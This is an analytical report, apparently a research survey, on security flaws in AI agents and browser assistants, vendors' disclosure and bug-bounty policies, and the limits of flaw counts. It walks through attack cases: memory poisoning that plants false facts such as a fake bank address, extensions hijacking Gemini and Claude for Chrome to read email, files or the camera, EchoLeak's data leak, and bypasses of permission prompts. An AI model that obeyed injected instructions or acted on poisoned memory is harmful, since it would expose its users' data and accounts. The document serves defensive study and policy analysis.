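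A patch of this kind normally fixes one place in the code. It would not stop attacks like those in Marzouk's study, which combined features that each worked as designed. A container helps more because it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, provided its own settings are safe.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts from earlier tasks. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into those notes, and the agent acts on it. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explainer from a software vendor, distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection by how long it lasts. An injected instruction normally stops working when the session ends, while a poisoned note may take effect days or weeks later, during an unrelated task.

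TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and later relies on it. Suppose a commenter on the recipe blog gets an agent to save a note that the user's bank has a new web address. The user may have forgotten the blog by the time the agent uses the address, and a filter that scans web pages would not check the note.

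A flaw in Ruflo let attackers change what its agents remembered. Installing the patch did not undo those changes, so patched agents could still be compromised. According to SC Media, users should also replace the account keys, audit the agents' memory and rebuild the containers from a clean copy.

SC Media calls this persistence a new class of risk, which seems a little strong, since an attacker who alters an ordinary customer database also leaves false records that remain after the flaw is patched. But agents' notes are harder to audit, because a false note may be a plausible sentence with no record of where it came from. Storing the source with each note would make clean-up easier, but it would not show the auditor which sources were false.

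Vectorize cites attack success rates of 80% to over 99% from academic studies of memory poisoning, but without the test conditions, these rates are weak evidence about any particular product.

### Add-ons and two flaws in AI browser assistants

Add-ons such as OpenClaw's skills, MCP servers and browser extensions give an agent or a browser new abilities. Some are malicious from the start, like hundreds of the skills on ClawHub, but others turn malicious later. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen attackers hijack or buy legitimate extensions and then send a malicious update to people who already had them. A marketplace that reviews each add-on only once would miss such an update.

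Browsers limit the damage an extension can do by letting it change web pages but not control the browser itself or other extensions. Two recent flaws let extensions get around that limit through an AI assistant.

An extension with basic permissions could take over Google's Gemini panel in Chrome. Once the user had opened the panel, the extension could switch on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of websites and read files on the computer. Unit 42 reported this flaw, CVE-2026-0628, to Google in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. CISA scored it 8.8 (high). Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a competing browser, but Google reproduced the problem, so there is little reason to doubt it.

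Another browser extension with access to Claude's website could make Claude for Chrome start tasks aimed at the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reported this in July, based on research by Manifold Security. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran without approval. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 (high) in the default mode and 9.6 (critical) in the other.

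After an earlier finding, Anthropic had restricted outside requests to a fixed set of tasks, so an extension could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. This reduced the harm, but extensions could still request the permitted tasks. As of 14 July, the remaining flaw had no patch or CVE number, and The Hacker News inspected the current version and confirmed that the flaw was still there.

Both are ordinary software flaws in the code around a model. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model, and the Claude flaw worked the same way whichever model the user chose, so better training would not fix it. Anthropic's newer action classifier might not help much either, because it compares an action with the user's request, and the software can mistake an extension's request for the user's. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, says most teams evaluate a browser agent as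 they would an extension. Checking the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this flaw, because the danger came from other extensions.

Google's patch also fixed only one instance of the flaw. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported in September that Forever Security had used the same idea to reach the assistants in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, CVE-2026-55945 (scored 4.2, medium), in July. In Edge, the extension could control the agent but could not read local files or use the camera. The findings for the other three products have no CVE numbers and rely on Forever Security's account.

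Manifold classifies its finding as indirect prompt injection. That seems wrong, because the agent was not following instructions in content it had read, and the label could lead engineers to look for the fault in the model when it is in the extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, goes further and describes four findings from July, including Manifold's and one about poisoned memory, as sharing a single flaw. They may be similar at a very general level, but checking who gives an order won't correct a false note in an agent's memory, so engineers still need to address them separately.

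### Are these flaws new?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models have brought new kinds of flaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found no evidence of a new type of coding weakness. Ma and colleagues found that flaws involving the model have a different mix of types from other flaws and are far more often critical.

| | Shifat and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
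|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GitHub advisories that mention terms such as "llm", "openai" or "mcp" | Records for 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI |
| What counts | Every advisory the search found | Only flaws that an attacker exploits through the model |
| Number | 295 | 41 of 2,888 |
| Rated critical | About 20% | 51.2% |

The definitions explain much of the difference. Both studies discuss unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds data from a file and can run code hidden in it. Shifat and colleagues include such a flaw in vLLM, software for running language models. Ma and colleagues exclude a similar one in another model library because the attack happens while the program loads a file and doesn't need any output from the model. They put flaws like this in a separate group of 75, which affect language-model software but don't involve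 the model. The types of flaw in that group look much like those in conventional software.

Shifat and colleagues' broad search also caught 35 advisories for packages whose main purpose is unrelated to language models. Their sample therefore mostly shows what goes wrong in software with some connection to language models. Ma and colleagues study what goes wrong when the model is a necessary step in the attack. Such cases are rare in public records. They made up 1.4% of the flaws Ma and colleagues collected, and 11 out of 1,229 in an earlier dataset they cite.

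The definition also partly explains the higher severity. In 20 of the 41 flaws, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. In another seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in seven more, the model chose or directed a privileged action. A flaw that lets an attacker run code usually gets a high severity score whether or not a model is involved, so a sample full of these flaws will contain many critical ones.

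The sample is also small. Even if the 41 were a random selection, the true share of critical flaws could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. In the paper's abstract, the critical share is 15.5 percentage points higher than that of other flaws in language-model software, but in the main text the gap is 28.8 points. The two figures may be based on different comparison groups.

Shifat and colleagues looked for new types of flaw by counting CWE labels, which people choose from an existing list. This weakens their negative result, because an unfamiliar flaw would probably still receive the closest familiar label. The ten most common labels in the sample were all conventional, led by code injection with 24 advisories.

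The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Code injection is prominent in both, and Ma and colleagues also describe their 41 flaws with existing CWE types. Shifat and colleagues say that the labels leave out how an attack reaches the faulty code. Their example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package, that is correctly labeled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack could travel through a prompt template.

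The evidence suggests that these flaws are new only in a fairly narrow sense. The coding mistakes are mostly old, but a model can pass an outsider's text to code that outsiders could not previously reach. Developers can still use the old fixes if they treat the model's output as untrusted input. Neither study covers closed products well, and a flaw that arises from combining several working features may never receive a CWE label.

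### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked list of security risks in web applications, also has a Top 10 for applications built on language models. In December 2025 it added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which includes hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools and abuse of its identity and privileges. Memory and context poisoning is sixth on the list.

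More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the OWASP list over more than a year. It was evaluated by a review board that included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP (2025) calls the list "globally peer-reviewed". The ranking appears to be based on these experts' judgement. OWASP describes the guidance as data-driven and grounded in real attacks, but its announcement doesn't mention any count of flaws, incidents or losses as a basis for the ranking.

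Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for such a list because public records leave out so much. But many of the experts have products to sell. The announcement quotes supporters from Zenity, ActiveFence, Lasso and Palo Alto Networks, security vendors that have all published findings about AI browsers or their filters. These companies know the attacks well, but they also benefit if customers worry about the risks their products address.

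Shifat and colleagues provide a partial check on OWASP's older list for language models. Two of them independently assigned the list's categories to 100 randomly chosen advisories from their set, and an advisory could have more than one category.

| OWASP category | Place in the 2025 list | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 17 |
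| Supply chain | 3 | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom or access) | 6 | 20 |
| System prompt leakage | 7 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 0 |

The order of the list doesn't follow the number of advisories. The ranking may still be right, because a rare flaw can be more harmful than a common one, and nobody publishes a software advisory each time a model gives a false answer. "Supply chain" is also a very broad label here, since every item in the sample is a flaw in an open-source package that other software may depend on. The check did not directly test the newer list for agents, but the first entry on that list is not necessarily the most frequent.

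### A taxonomy built from research papers

For *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) searched six databases, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and grouped the attacks in them into 13 types. The types cover four layers of an agent. The perception layer takes in text and images, the "brain" layer plans, the action layer runs tools and code, and the interaction layer exchanges messages with other agents and outside systems.

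| Layer | Example of an attack | Papers, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Prompt injection | 56 |
| Brain | Changing the agent's goal | 35 |
| Action | Misuse of a tool | 4 |
| Interaction | Impersonating another agent | 24 |

Hossain and colleagues note that these figures show what researchers wrote about rather than where products fail. A researcher needs only access to a model to study prompt injection, but needs a working agent to test the action layer. In Ma and colleagues' sample, by contrast, 34 of the 41 flaws involve running code or queries from the model or taking actions on its behalf.

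The count of four papers may also be too low, because Hossain and colleagues' table cites nine different studies for the action layer. Nine out of 85 would still be a small share, but it would weaken their claim that perception papers outnumber action papers by 14 to one.

The count of 13 types is not firm either. The researchers started with 23 candidate types and merged similar ones, but their two summary tables list 15 and 14. The tables put memory poisoning in the brain layer, while the text discusses it under interaction. OWASP's agentic list has a single entry for poisoned memory and context, whereas the taxonomy's tables separate an agent's memory from the documents it searches. Either choice is defensible, so a difference in the number of types between two taxonomies mostly reflects how finely each divides the subject.

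More seriously, the taxonomy has no obvious place for some of the most common flaws in real agents. Its closest type to missing authorisation is one agent impersonating another, which doesn't describe a stranger giving OpenClaw orders under an approved username. It also has no type for data crossing between websites or for a malicious browser extension. OWASP's agentic list does have an entry for identity and privilege abuse. A developer who tested an agent only against the taxonomy's 13 types could fail to check who is allowed to send it messages.

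## How findings are reported to vendors and what vendors accept

In coordinated disclosure, a tester tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes it later. The practice developed around ordinary software and suits agents less well. Vendors differ in which reports about agents they accept and in whether they tell the public afterwards.

### From private report to publication

Suppose a tester discovers that a comment on a recipe blog can make a browser's agent read the user's email. She reports it to the vendor, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and includes a proof of concept that she ran on her own account. The vendor acknowledges the report, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days. The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the attack and, if they succeed, rate its severity and work on a fix. The tester checks the fix and then publishes her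 findings. Ideally, the vendor publishes an advisory at the same time.

Reporting can fail at the first step, as when Perplexity couldn't open SquareX's report on Comet. According to TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*, Perplexity's disclosure programme never replied to SquareX's submission. But SquareX noticed that a silent update to Comet had stopped its demonstration from working, so users apparently got a fix.

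Many testers set a deadline so that a vendor can't delay publication forever. From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for a finished patch to reach users. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the 90-day deadline will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. According to *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you* (Owen, 2026), the team will publish on schedule whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

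Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for all others. The change takes effect in 2027, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

Deadlines are shorter mainly because AI has made it more likely that someone else, possibly a criminal, will find the same flaw while the vendor works on it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet about the flaw while the patch spreads doesn't protect anyone. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

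A short deadline risks making the details of a flaw public before a fix exists. Under a 30-day limit, Zenity would have published its Comet attack before Perplexity had even acknowledged it. Perplexity might have worked faster with a deadline that close, but fast fixes can be incomplete, as its two-day fix for Brave's report was.

The argument about patches also depends on where the software runs. If people install the program, as with Gemini CLI, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what was fixed. When a vendor changes a filter on its own servers, outsiders have no patch to study and every user gets the change at once. For hosted agents, then, the main reason for short deadlines is the risk that someone else finds the flaw.

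When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's software, its deadlines let the vendor know when the details will come out. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, those researchers must keep a flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may publish. The rules set no date for that confirmation, though they also refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines, so a researcher may not know when the details will come out. Google is less restrictive, writing in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it doesn't try to control which issues researchers disclose or how.

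### Why agents make this harder

Reproducing a flaw is difficult when the same text works on one run and fails on the next. OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of a prompt injection only if the injection works at least 50% of the time. This keeps staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If an injection works 30% of the time and an attacker sends it in ten separate emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent.

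A tester and a vendor can also disagree in good faith about whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-run tests. Such disagreements are much easier to settle when the report gives the number of attempts, the date and the model than when it only includes a video of one successful attack.

Retesting has a similar problem. With installed software, a tester can check the version number to confirm that she has the patch, but the model behind a hosted agent may change without notice. If an old attack stops working, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, a new model may happen to resist that wording, or the attack may have failed by chance. Another update could make the attack work again. A fix may also block only the wording in her report. It helps if the vendor says what it changed, since a block in the browser's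 code, such as Comet's block on local files, is easier to check than extra training for the model.

Disclosure is hard to time when several vendors share a design fault. If the fastest vendor publishes its fix, attackers learn what to try on the others, but if everyone waits, publication is delayed until the slowest vendor is ready. Roesner and Kohlbrenner dealt with this by giving all seven browser makers the same notice.

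Publication can help vendors that never received a report. One of Brave's researchers writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas. This is the researcher's own account of the work's influence.

### What five vendors accept

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw, and its rules show what the vendor regards as a flaw. All the vendors with detailed public rules exclude at least some *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to break its own content rules. They treat indirect prompt injection less consistently.

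| Vendor | When prompt injection counts | Some exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An outsider's text reliably makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data | Jailbreaks; injections that work less than half the time |
| Anthropic | The public rules cover code and infrastructure and don't mention it | Jailbreaks; harm from edits that Claude Code makes in its auto-accept mode |
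| Google | It causes harm such as a rogue action or a data leak | Jailbreaks and alignment issues |
| Microsoft | It takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user | Attacks that affect only the attacker; types of flaw for which Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations |
| Perplexity | The help page gives no rule | The help page lists none |

OpenAI handles reports of prompt injection and other harmful agent behaviour through a safety bounty that it opened in March 2026 alongside its security bounty. The safety bounty accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, so OpenAI can pay for a prompt injection report without classifying the flaw as a vulnerability. Because OpenAI's CVE policy covers security issues, the public CVE catalogue may never list that flaw. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives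 the top reward as $7,500. For harmful agent behaviour outside the listed categories, a researcher must show "plausible and material harm".

Microsoft has the most precise rules. Its severity guide for AI systems rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data or acts for that user without a click, and as important if the attack needs clicks. An injection that only changes the model's answer gets no severity rating. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a service's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a vulnerability.

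The reward depends on the type of flaw as well as its severity. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which also covers Copilot in Edge, pays up to $30,000 for critical code injection but at most $8,000 for critical "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable amount, so a prompt injection that leaks data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure.

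Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, probably pays for the harm a prompt injection causes and not for the injection alone, which would explain why press accounts seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. But according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* also lists phishing and model theft among the qualifying harms, and gives the basic maximum as $20,000, which a multiplier for report quality can raise to $30,000.

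Chrome has its own rewards for reporting breaches of its agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) lists three kinds of injection that qualify: those that cause rogue actions without confirmation, take data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or get past a defence that should have stopped them.

Anthropic's public rules, dated 7 May 2026, are less clear. They exclude "issues related to model content and responses". If hidden text makes Claude Code leak a password, it is unclear from the rules whether that counts as a flaw in the code around the model or merely a bad response from the model, and a researcher could argue either. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't resolve this, since its examples are conventional web flaws.

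Anthropic's rules are clearer about the automatic edits that Marzouk reported in Claude Code. Anthropic considers these the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability. It is also working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warns that it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Model safety has a separate programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

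Perplexity tells outsiders the least about which flaws it accepts. Its page *Where do I report security issues?* directs them to its Security Center or its disclosure programme without describing the scope of either. A company spokesperson quoted by PPC Land mentioned "a pretty robust bounty program". Researchers have to guess what that programme covers from past decisions. For example, Perplexity gave Zenity's calendar attack a high rating and initially rejected LayerX's report on links.

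### The argument over scope

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting which reports they accept. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to useful features and call for safeguards. An AI browser has to read pages that strangers wrote, so a vendor can't remove the risk this creates without removing the product. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. A vendor that paid for every new wording of an injection would keep paying for reports of a root cause it already knows about.

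Vendors also have too many reports to read. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Apple capped the number of bugs that one researcher may file. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million or more to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million paid to 344 researchers. Some of the additional reports are therefore valid, and requiring a working attack and a clear victim helps staff find them.

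Researchers object that a narrow scope also limits which flaws users hear about. Their main example is Guan's work on coding agents from three companies, which paid bounties but published no advisories. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Lyons (2026) quotes Guan as saying that some users "are pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their projects are set to stay on one particular release.

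The Register argued, in an article that ThreatCluster reposted, that AI vendors tend to call such flaws "expected behavior" and at most add a warning to their documentation. In Guan's case, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its documentation. It paid $100, the amount its May rules offer for a report that leads to a documentation change, so the severity score seems to have had little effect on the reward.

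Vendors could also abuse the exclusion for flaws that await a broad fix, because neither Microsoft's nor Anthropic's rules set a time limit on it. Perplexity raised its rating of ActiveFence's report only after publication, which gave other researchers a reason to publish early.

Vendors have a much stronger case for refusing payment than for not notifying users. A company can refuse to pay for the hundredth version of a known attack and still tell users which release is safe or which setting to change. An advisory costs little compared with a bounty, and the users affected by what Guan reported needed one regardless of the bounty's size.

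### EchoLeak and CVE records for hosted services

Prompt injection flaws in hosted AI services can receive CVE records. One example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's email, documents and chats. An outsider's instructions could make Copilot disclose data without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

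An outsider's text led Copilot to disclose data that the outsider had no right to see. This crossed a security boundary, so it was a vulnerability and not just a strange answer, which is the first reason to give it a CVE number. Under Microsoft's current guide, it would be rated critical because the user didn't have to click anything.

The CVE Program also allows CVE numbers for flaws in hosted services, even though customers can't patch a vendor's servers. EchoLeak met the programme's test of significant harm, but a vendor that assigns numbers only when customers have to act could have decided against giving it one.

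As the vendor, Microsoft had the first say, and the researchers could have gone over its head only once the flaw was public.

A vulnerability record is still useful when customers have no patch to install. A customer's security team can look up the number, ask Microsoft when customers were exposed, and check its own logs for signs of theft. However, customers can't confirm the fix by checking a version number.

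Some users of the coding agents in Guan's findings had to move to a newer release, so the practical case for a CVE record was stronger than for EchoLeak. The three companies still issued none. A missing CVE record for an AI product may therefore reflect the vendor's choice rather than the seriousness of the flaw.

Microsoft ran a bounty specifically for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. The bounty excluded flaws that Microsoft could fix by changing only the documentation, whereas Anthropic pays $100 for flaws of this kind. Reports outside the programme's scope could still qualify for Microsoft's standard awards.

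### How vendors responded in the cases

Vendors and testers can disagree about whether a flaw is fixed. Perplexity's spokesperson said the summary flaw reported by Brave was fixed, but Brave's later tests found that it partly remained. The table uses the tester's last known result where there is one. It leaves out the scans of MCP servers because Ananto and colleagues don't say how many of their findings they reported to maintainers. Its MCP entry instead comes from ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools*, a brief second-hand summary of a reported design flaw that puts 200,000 servers at risk.

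| Response | Vendor and finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Perplexity: Comet's agent could read local files | Zenity confirmed the second patch |
| Fixed | Google: extensions could take over Chrome's Gemini panel | Google issued a patch and the flaw has a CVE record |
| Partly fixed | Perplexity: page text could steer Comet during a summary | Brave found that the first fix was incomplete and later reported the problem again |
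| Partly fixed | Anthropic: extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome | A fixed list of tasks limited the harm, but the flaw remained in July 2026 |
| Declined, then fixed | Perplexity: links could carry instructions to Comet | Perplexity first saw no security impact, then reportedly deployed a fix |
| Declined | OpenAI: Atlas could carry data between sites | OpenAI wanted a full end-to-end injection, and later retired Atlas |
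| Declined | Anthropic: design flaw in MCP | Anthropic reportedly won't patch it |
| Unanswered | Perplexity: faint text in screenshots could steer Comet | Brave's timeline lists no reply |
| Unanswered | Anthropic and Firefox: the seven-browser study | Neither had replied when the researchers finished the paper |
| Documented as a known risk | Anthropic: automatic edits in Claude Code could lead to code running | Users have to read the warning and change how they work |
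| Documented as a known risk | OpenClaw: prompt injection that bypasses no other control | Maintainers close such reports, and the documentation advises limiting the agent's access |

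## What a flaw count can and cannot show

OpenClaw has hundreds of public advisories, while the three companies that paid Guan for flaws in their coding agents published none about them. A reader who looked only at advisories would conclude that OpenClaw is less secure. It may well be, but the totals alone can't establish it. To get from "people have reported more flaws in A than in B" to "A is less secure than B", we have to assume five things:

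- Testers searched both products equally hard.
- The flaws they found became public equally often.
- Everyone counted flaws by the same rule.
- The flaws are about equally severe, and attackers can reach them about equally easily.
- The flaws that testers found are a fair sample of the ones they missed.

People who work with these figures have long complained about this inference. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who both helped maintain large vulnerability databases, wrote that analysts routinely misuse vulnerability totals to compare competing products.

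### Testing the five assumptions

Search effort is the hardest to check. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla wanted to know whether a program's flaws run out as people find them. The rate of discovery could fall because fewer flaws remained or because testers lost interest, so he needed a measure of their effort. His only measure was the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain.

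A few people can change a flaw count considerably. Christey and Martin attribute an August 2008 spike in reports of one type of file-handling flaw to a single researcher. The AI security firm Aisle reported that its system found all 12 of the previously unknown flaws disclosed in the January 2026 patch for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to the security company Intel 471. OpenClaw's first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit.

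The share of known flaws that people make public varies just as much, as Guan's unpublished findings show. Christey and Martin mention a researcher who published many flaws in industrial control systems, then began keeping new ones private to give his business an advantage. Public reports of such flaws could then decline even if the systems had not improved. Vendors can also leave flaws unreported. In *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter note that the system's developers once carried out an extensive audit and fixed numerous flaws without reporting them.

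Christey and Martin use the term "abstraction bias" for differences in counting rules, such as when one database gives ten flaws a single identifier and another gives each flaw its own. In Marzouk's study of coding assistants, three editor features led to ten CVE records. According to Intel 471, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 112 issues in Firefox during a two-week project in February 2026. Of these, 22 received CVE numbers and 14 were high severity, so a headline could fairly use any of the three figures.

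A change in how flaws are counted can also look like a change in the product. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of CVE records, notes that the Linux project became able to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The difference between Linux's totals for 2023 and 2024 would largely reflect this change in how CVE numbers were assigned.

Severity differs widely even within one study. In Ananto and colleagues' scan of MCP servers, tools that merely returned hostile markup far outnumbered command injections. Severity scores only partly account for these differences because database staff often assume the worst when a report is vague, as Christey and Martin found.

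Exposure depends on how people use the product. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites. Answering anyone on the internet is correct behaviour for a public server but a vulnerability in one meant for a local network. Similarly, many of OpenClaw's authorisation flaws matter only when several people share an agent.

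OpenClaw also shows why the flaws found so far may not represent the rest. In the February snapshot that Suwansathit and colleagues used, the command policy had the most advisories of any component, 46 out of 190. By mid-April the gateway and the message channels had both overtaken it. A developer who had used the February figures to decide where to look next would have started in the wrong place. Three other components went from no advisories to a combined six, and the researchers attribute these low numbers to novelty "rather than an absence of risk". That is plausible, but the numbers would also be low if those components were fairly sound.

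A comparative study avoids some of these problems. In the University of Washington study, one team ran the same tests on all seven browsers within a few weeks. But the study's "four of seven" figure counts browsers, so it doesn't show how many flaws each one has.

### Two products with misleading totals

Suppose Product A has 50 flaws. Testers find 80% of them, and each of those is recorded twice. Product B has 200 flaws, but testers find only 10% of them, and each of those is recorded once. Both vendors fix every flaw that testers find.

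| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 50 | 200 |
| Flaws found and fixed | 40 | 20 |
| Published records | 80 | 20 |
| Flaws left | 10 | 180 |

Product A has four times as many records as Product B, although it started with a quarter as many flaws as B and now has one-eighteenth as many.

If *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *d* the share that testers find and *r* the number of records per flaw, then:

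records = *N* × *d* × *r*

flaws left = *N* × (1 − *d*)

The public sees only the number of records. In the example, the ratio between the two products' records is four to one when it should be one to four, so it is wrong by a factor of 16. Duplicate records account for a factor of 2 and unequal searching for a factor of 8. An analyst who removed every duplicate would still count 40 flaws against 20 and rank the products in the wrong order.

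The formula is useful even if we don't know *d*. After removing duplicates, we can ask how unequal the search would have to be to explain the gap. Here, testers would only need to have found twice as large a share of A's flaws as of B's, which is easy to believe if A is famous and its code is public. A gap of a hundred to one would be much harder to explain by unequal searching.

A product with fewer remaining flaws isn't necessarily safer, either. If one of A's ten remaining flaws lets a stranger run commands, and B's 180 only let someone add false lines to a log, A is more dangerous. The comparison also holds only if people install the fixes. Someone who still runs the old version of A has all 50 flaws, and attackers can read descriptions of 40 of them.

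### Estimating the total from two teams

In practice nobody knows what share of a product's flaws testers have found, but it can be estimated with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs in a pond: you catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many frogs in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team of testers finds 20 flaws (*n*₁), a second team finds 15 (*n*₂), and 6 flaws are on both lists (*m*). The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the product, then its 15 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

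*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Geer recommends a corrected formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 47. The result also depends heavily on the overlap. With the simple formula, four flaws in common would give an estimate of 75, and eight would give about 38.

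Geer's conditions for the frogs are that marking does not change their behaviour, marked frogs mix fully with the rest, each frog is equally likely to be caught, the sampling is quick, and the population does not change between catches. For software, this means roughly that the teams work independently, all flaws are equally easy to find, and the product does not change. The teams must also be able to tell when they have found the same flaw.

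Teams that share methods break the first of these conditions. Suppose both run the same scanner and try the same published attacks, so that 12 flaws are on both lists instead of 6. The estimated total falls to 25. The teams have found 23 different flaws and would conclude that only two are left, when the true number is 27. Flaws that are easy to find cause the same error, because both teams find them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise say in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults.

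Researchers have long disagreed about how often testers find the same flaws. In a mailing-list exchange about Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. The question may matter more now because many testers use the same few AI models, which could lead them to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

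The estimate can also be too high. In Ananto and colleagues' comparison of scanners, ToFu flagged 118 servers, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, and both flagged 71 of the same servers. The formula gives about 198 flawed servers out of 273. But the two scanners use different definitions of a flaw, and Claude Sonnet 5's list probably includes false alarms. Both problems reduce the overlap, which raises the estimate.

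Prompt injection causes a more basic difficulty, because there is no agreed rule for when two variants of an injection count as the same flaw. Suppose two teams test the browser from the recipe example. One reports 20 wordings that steer the agent and the other reports 15, and no two wordings are identical. The overlap is zero, so the simple formula gives no finite answer. If the teams instead treat all the wordings as one flaw, because they all exploit the browser's failure to separate page text from the user's request, both teams have found the same flaw and the estimated total is one. Other groupings could give almost any figure in between, much as a reader could count one flaw or five in the Trail of Bits audit of Comet.

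Spring argues that all modern software has an essentially unlimited supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities. His case rests on Rice's theorem, which is that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem rules out a general method for finding every flaw, but Spring's claim about the total number seems too strong, because a fixed release has a finite amount of code and so a finite number of places to repair. His conclusion fits prompt injection better, since attackers can always write another prompt. His practical advice, to distribute patches quickly and build systems that can withstand attacks, is sensible in either case.

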